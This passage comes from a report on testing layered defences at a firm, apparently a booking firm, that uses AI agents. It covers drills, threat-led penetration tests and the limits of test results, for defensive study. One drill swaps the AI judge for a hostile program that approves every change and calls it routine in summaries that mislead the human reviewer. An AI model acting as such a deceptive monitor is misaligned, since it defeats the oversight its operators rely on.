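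*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 controlled runs across five agent systems, with ten types of fault, including corrupted tool output and a bypassed safeguard. It matches faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input. This is worth copying because agents' behaviour varies even without a fault, and the firm needs to know what the fault changed. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories and includes permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. It concludes that making a model larger does not make it fault-tolerant, so a firm should not expect a larger model to remove the need for drills.

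The booking firm could start with four drills in a copy of its system, deciding beforehand what counts as a pass:

| Drill | Required result | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the connection to Anthropic for two hours | Agents lose access to customer records within a minute | Pass, but unranked alerts pile up and staff overlook a serious one |
| Revoke the main administrator account | The account stops working within five minutes | Fail: a session that was already open works for another 50 minutes |
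| Move the judge from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Joint misses do not rise | Fail: the judge's own misses fall from 100 to 80, but joint misses rise from 12 to 17 |
| Restore last night's backup without an agent | Bookings return within four hours | Fail: it takes nine, because the instructions were on the server that staff were restoring |

In the third drill, the new judge is more accurate, but more of its remaining misses are changes that the other layers also miss.

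A fifth drill assumes that an attacker controls one of the AI components, so the firm does not have to find out how an attacker could do this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested a safety system for self-driving cars in a simulator by recording the AI driver's actions on a clear road and replaying them with an obstacle in the way. The car then behaved as if the AI had not seen the obstacle, so the test could show how the safety system responded.

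The firm could similarly replace its judge with a simple program that approves every change and describes it as routine in the reviewer's summary. In the removal test, 36 harmful changes got through without the judge. With a hostile judge, the number might be 90, because the false summaries also mislead the reviewer. The firm should repeat the drill for the agents, the alert ranking and the restoration agent, and measure the damage each could do. If the database's limit of 200 records a day holds throughout, the firm has good evidence that the limit does not depend on those components.

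A drill should continue after everything has restarted. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, includes finishing interrupted work and reconciling the outcomes as part of recovery. An agent that stopped halfway through a task might have cancelled a booking without refunding the guest, so the firm should compare its bookings, payments and messages after each drill. It should also measure more than the length of the disruption. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that British regulators found the most mature financial firms also considering the value and volume of disrupted business.

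### Threat-led penetration tests

In a threat-led penetration test, skilled testers imitate the attackers most likely to target an organisation and try to reach an agreed goal on its live systems. They can use a deceived employee, a stolen password and a badly configured server in the same attack, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines one system on its own.

Under DORA, the EU requires selected financial firms to run these tests. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the European Central Bank's standard for such tests, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Gathering intelligence about likely attackers typically takes about four weeks, and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm normally knows about the test, so that other staff behave as usual. If the testers get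 stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the later defences. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together.

Such tests can crash live systems or expose real data, so a small firm may prefer a limited version. The booking firm could ask outside testers to copy one invented customer record placed in the live database. If the testers have not got in after two weeks, the firm could give them an ordinary developer's login and see whether the other layers stop them.

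The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 threat-led tests of British financial institutions. It counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. This is not a success rate, because the summary does not say how many tactics failed. The weaknesses that testers exploited included:

- passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders;
- administrator accounts with too much access;
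- poor separation between development and live systems;
- badly tuned monitoring;
- helpdesks that did little to check a caller's identity.

None of these weaknesses requires AI, and several, such as an administrator account with too much access, can undermine more than one layer.

Regulators are starting to add AI to these exercises. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England is updating its threat-led tests to account for attackers with more capable AI, and will include an advanced-AI scenario in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption. In October 2026 the industry rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider. UK Finance, the banking trade body, notes that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms at once, as an attack on it could.

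Official advice on testing a firm's own AI agents is less developed. The DFSA paper covers shared dependencies, control over what agents may do, and continuity and recovery tests, but states that it is not regulatory guidance. A firm that uses agents therefore has to adapt general resilience tests to them.

### Why a pass does not guarantee the next result

A good result applies only to the attacks in the test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the AI checking model let through 3% of one kind of attack. It let through 19% of another kind, even though the researchers used only a thirtieth of the search effort. A firm that tested only the first kind and assumed the result held for the second would have underestimated the second's miss rate by a factor of about six.

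Attackers can also learn what a test contains. Ghanem advises firms to keep their test cases secret and change them regularly. The booking firm should also stop measuring its defences with any case it has used to improve a layer. If it writes new rules to stop the 12 changes that got past every layer, those rules will stop the same changes next time, but that is little evidence that they will stop changes the rule writers have not seen. The firm needs fresh cases to measure the improvement, preferably from people who did not write the rules.

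### What the results would mean for the four views

The four approaches to layered defence predict different results, so these tests can help a firm choose between them.

| View | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Add AI as a further layer | Removing the AI layer lets through many attacks that nothing else catches, and keeping it causes few false alarms |
| Put independence before the number of layers | Joint misses far exceed the number predicted, and separating a shared dependency reduces them more than another layer does |
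| Rely on fixed limits | Attackers who adapt get past the AI checks, but the damage stays within the limits |
| Use fewer and simpler defences | Removing a layer barely increases misses but prevents many false alarms or outages, or testers break in through a security tool |

One firm's evidence can support several views. At the booking firm, the judge is the only layer that prevents the theft of customer records, which supports adding AI. Hiding the summary cut joint misses from 12 to five, which supports independence. If the reviewer had still caught only eight extra changes with the summary hidden, while causing 14 false alarms, the firm would have had a reason to reserve human review for the most dangerous changes.

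Before it sees any test results, the firm should write down which results would make it keep, change or remove each layer. Otherwise its staff can find a reason to keep whatever they already have. The firm should also repeat any test that gives a surprising result before spending money in response. Yang withdrew seven conclusions during the study of rules and judges because further checks did not support them.
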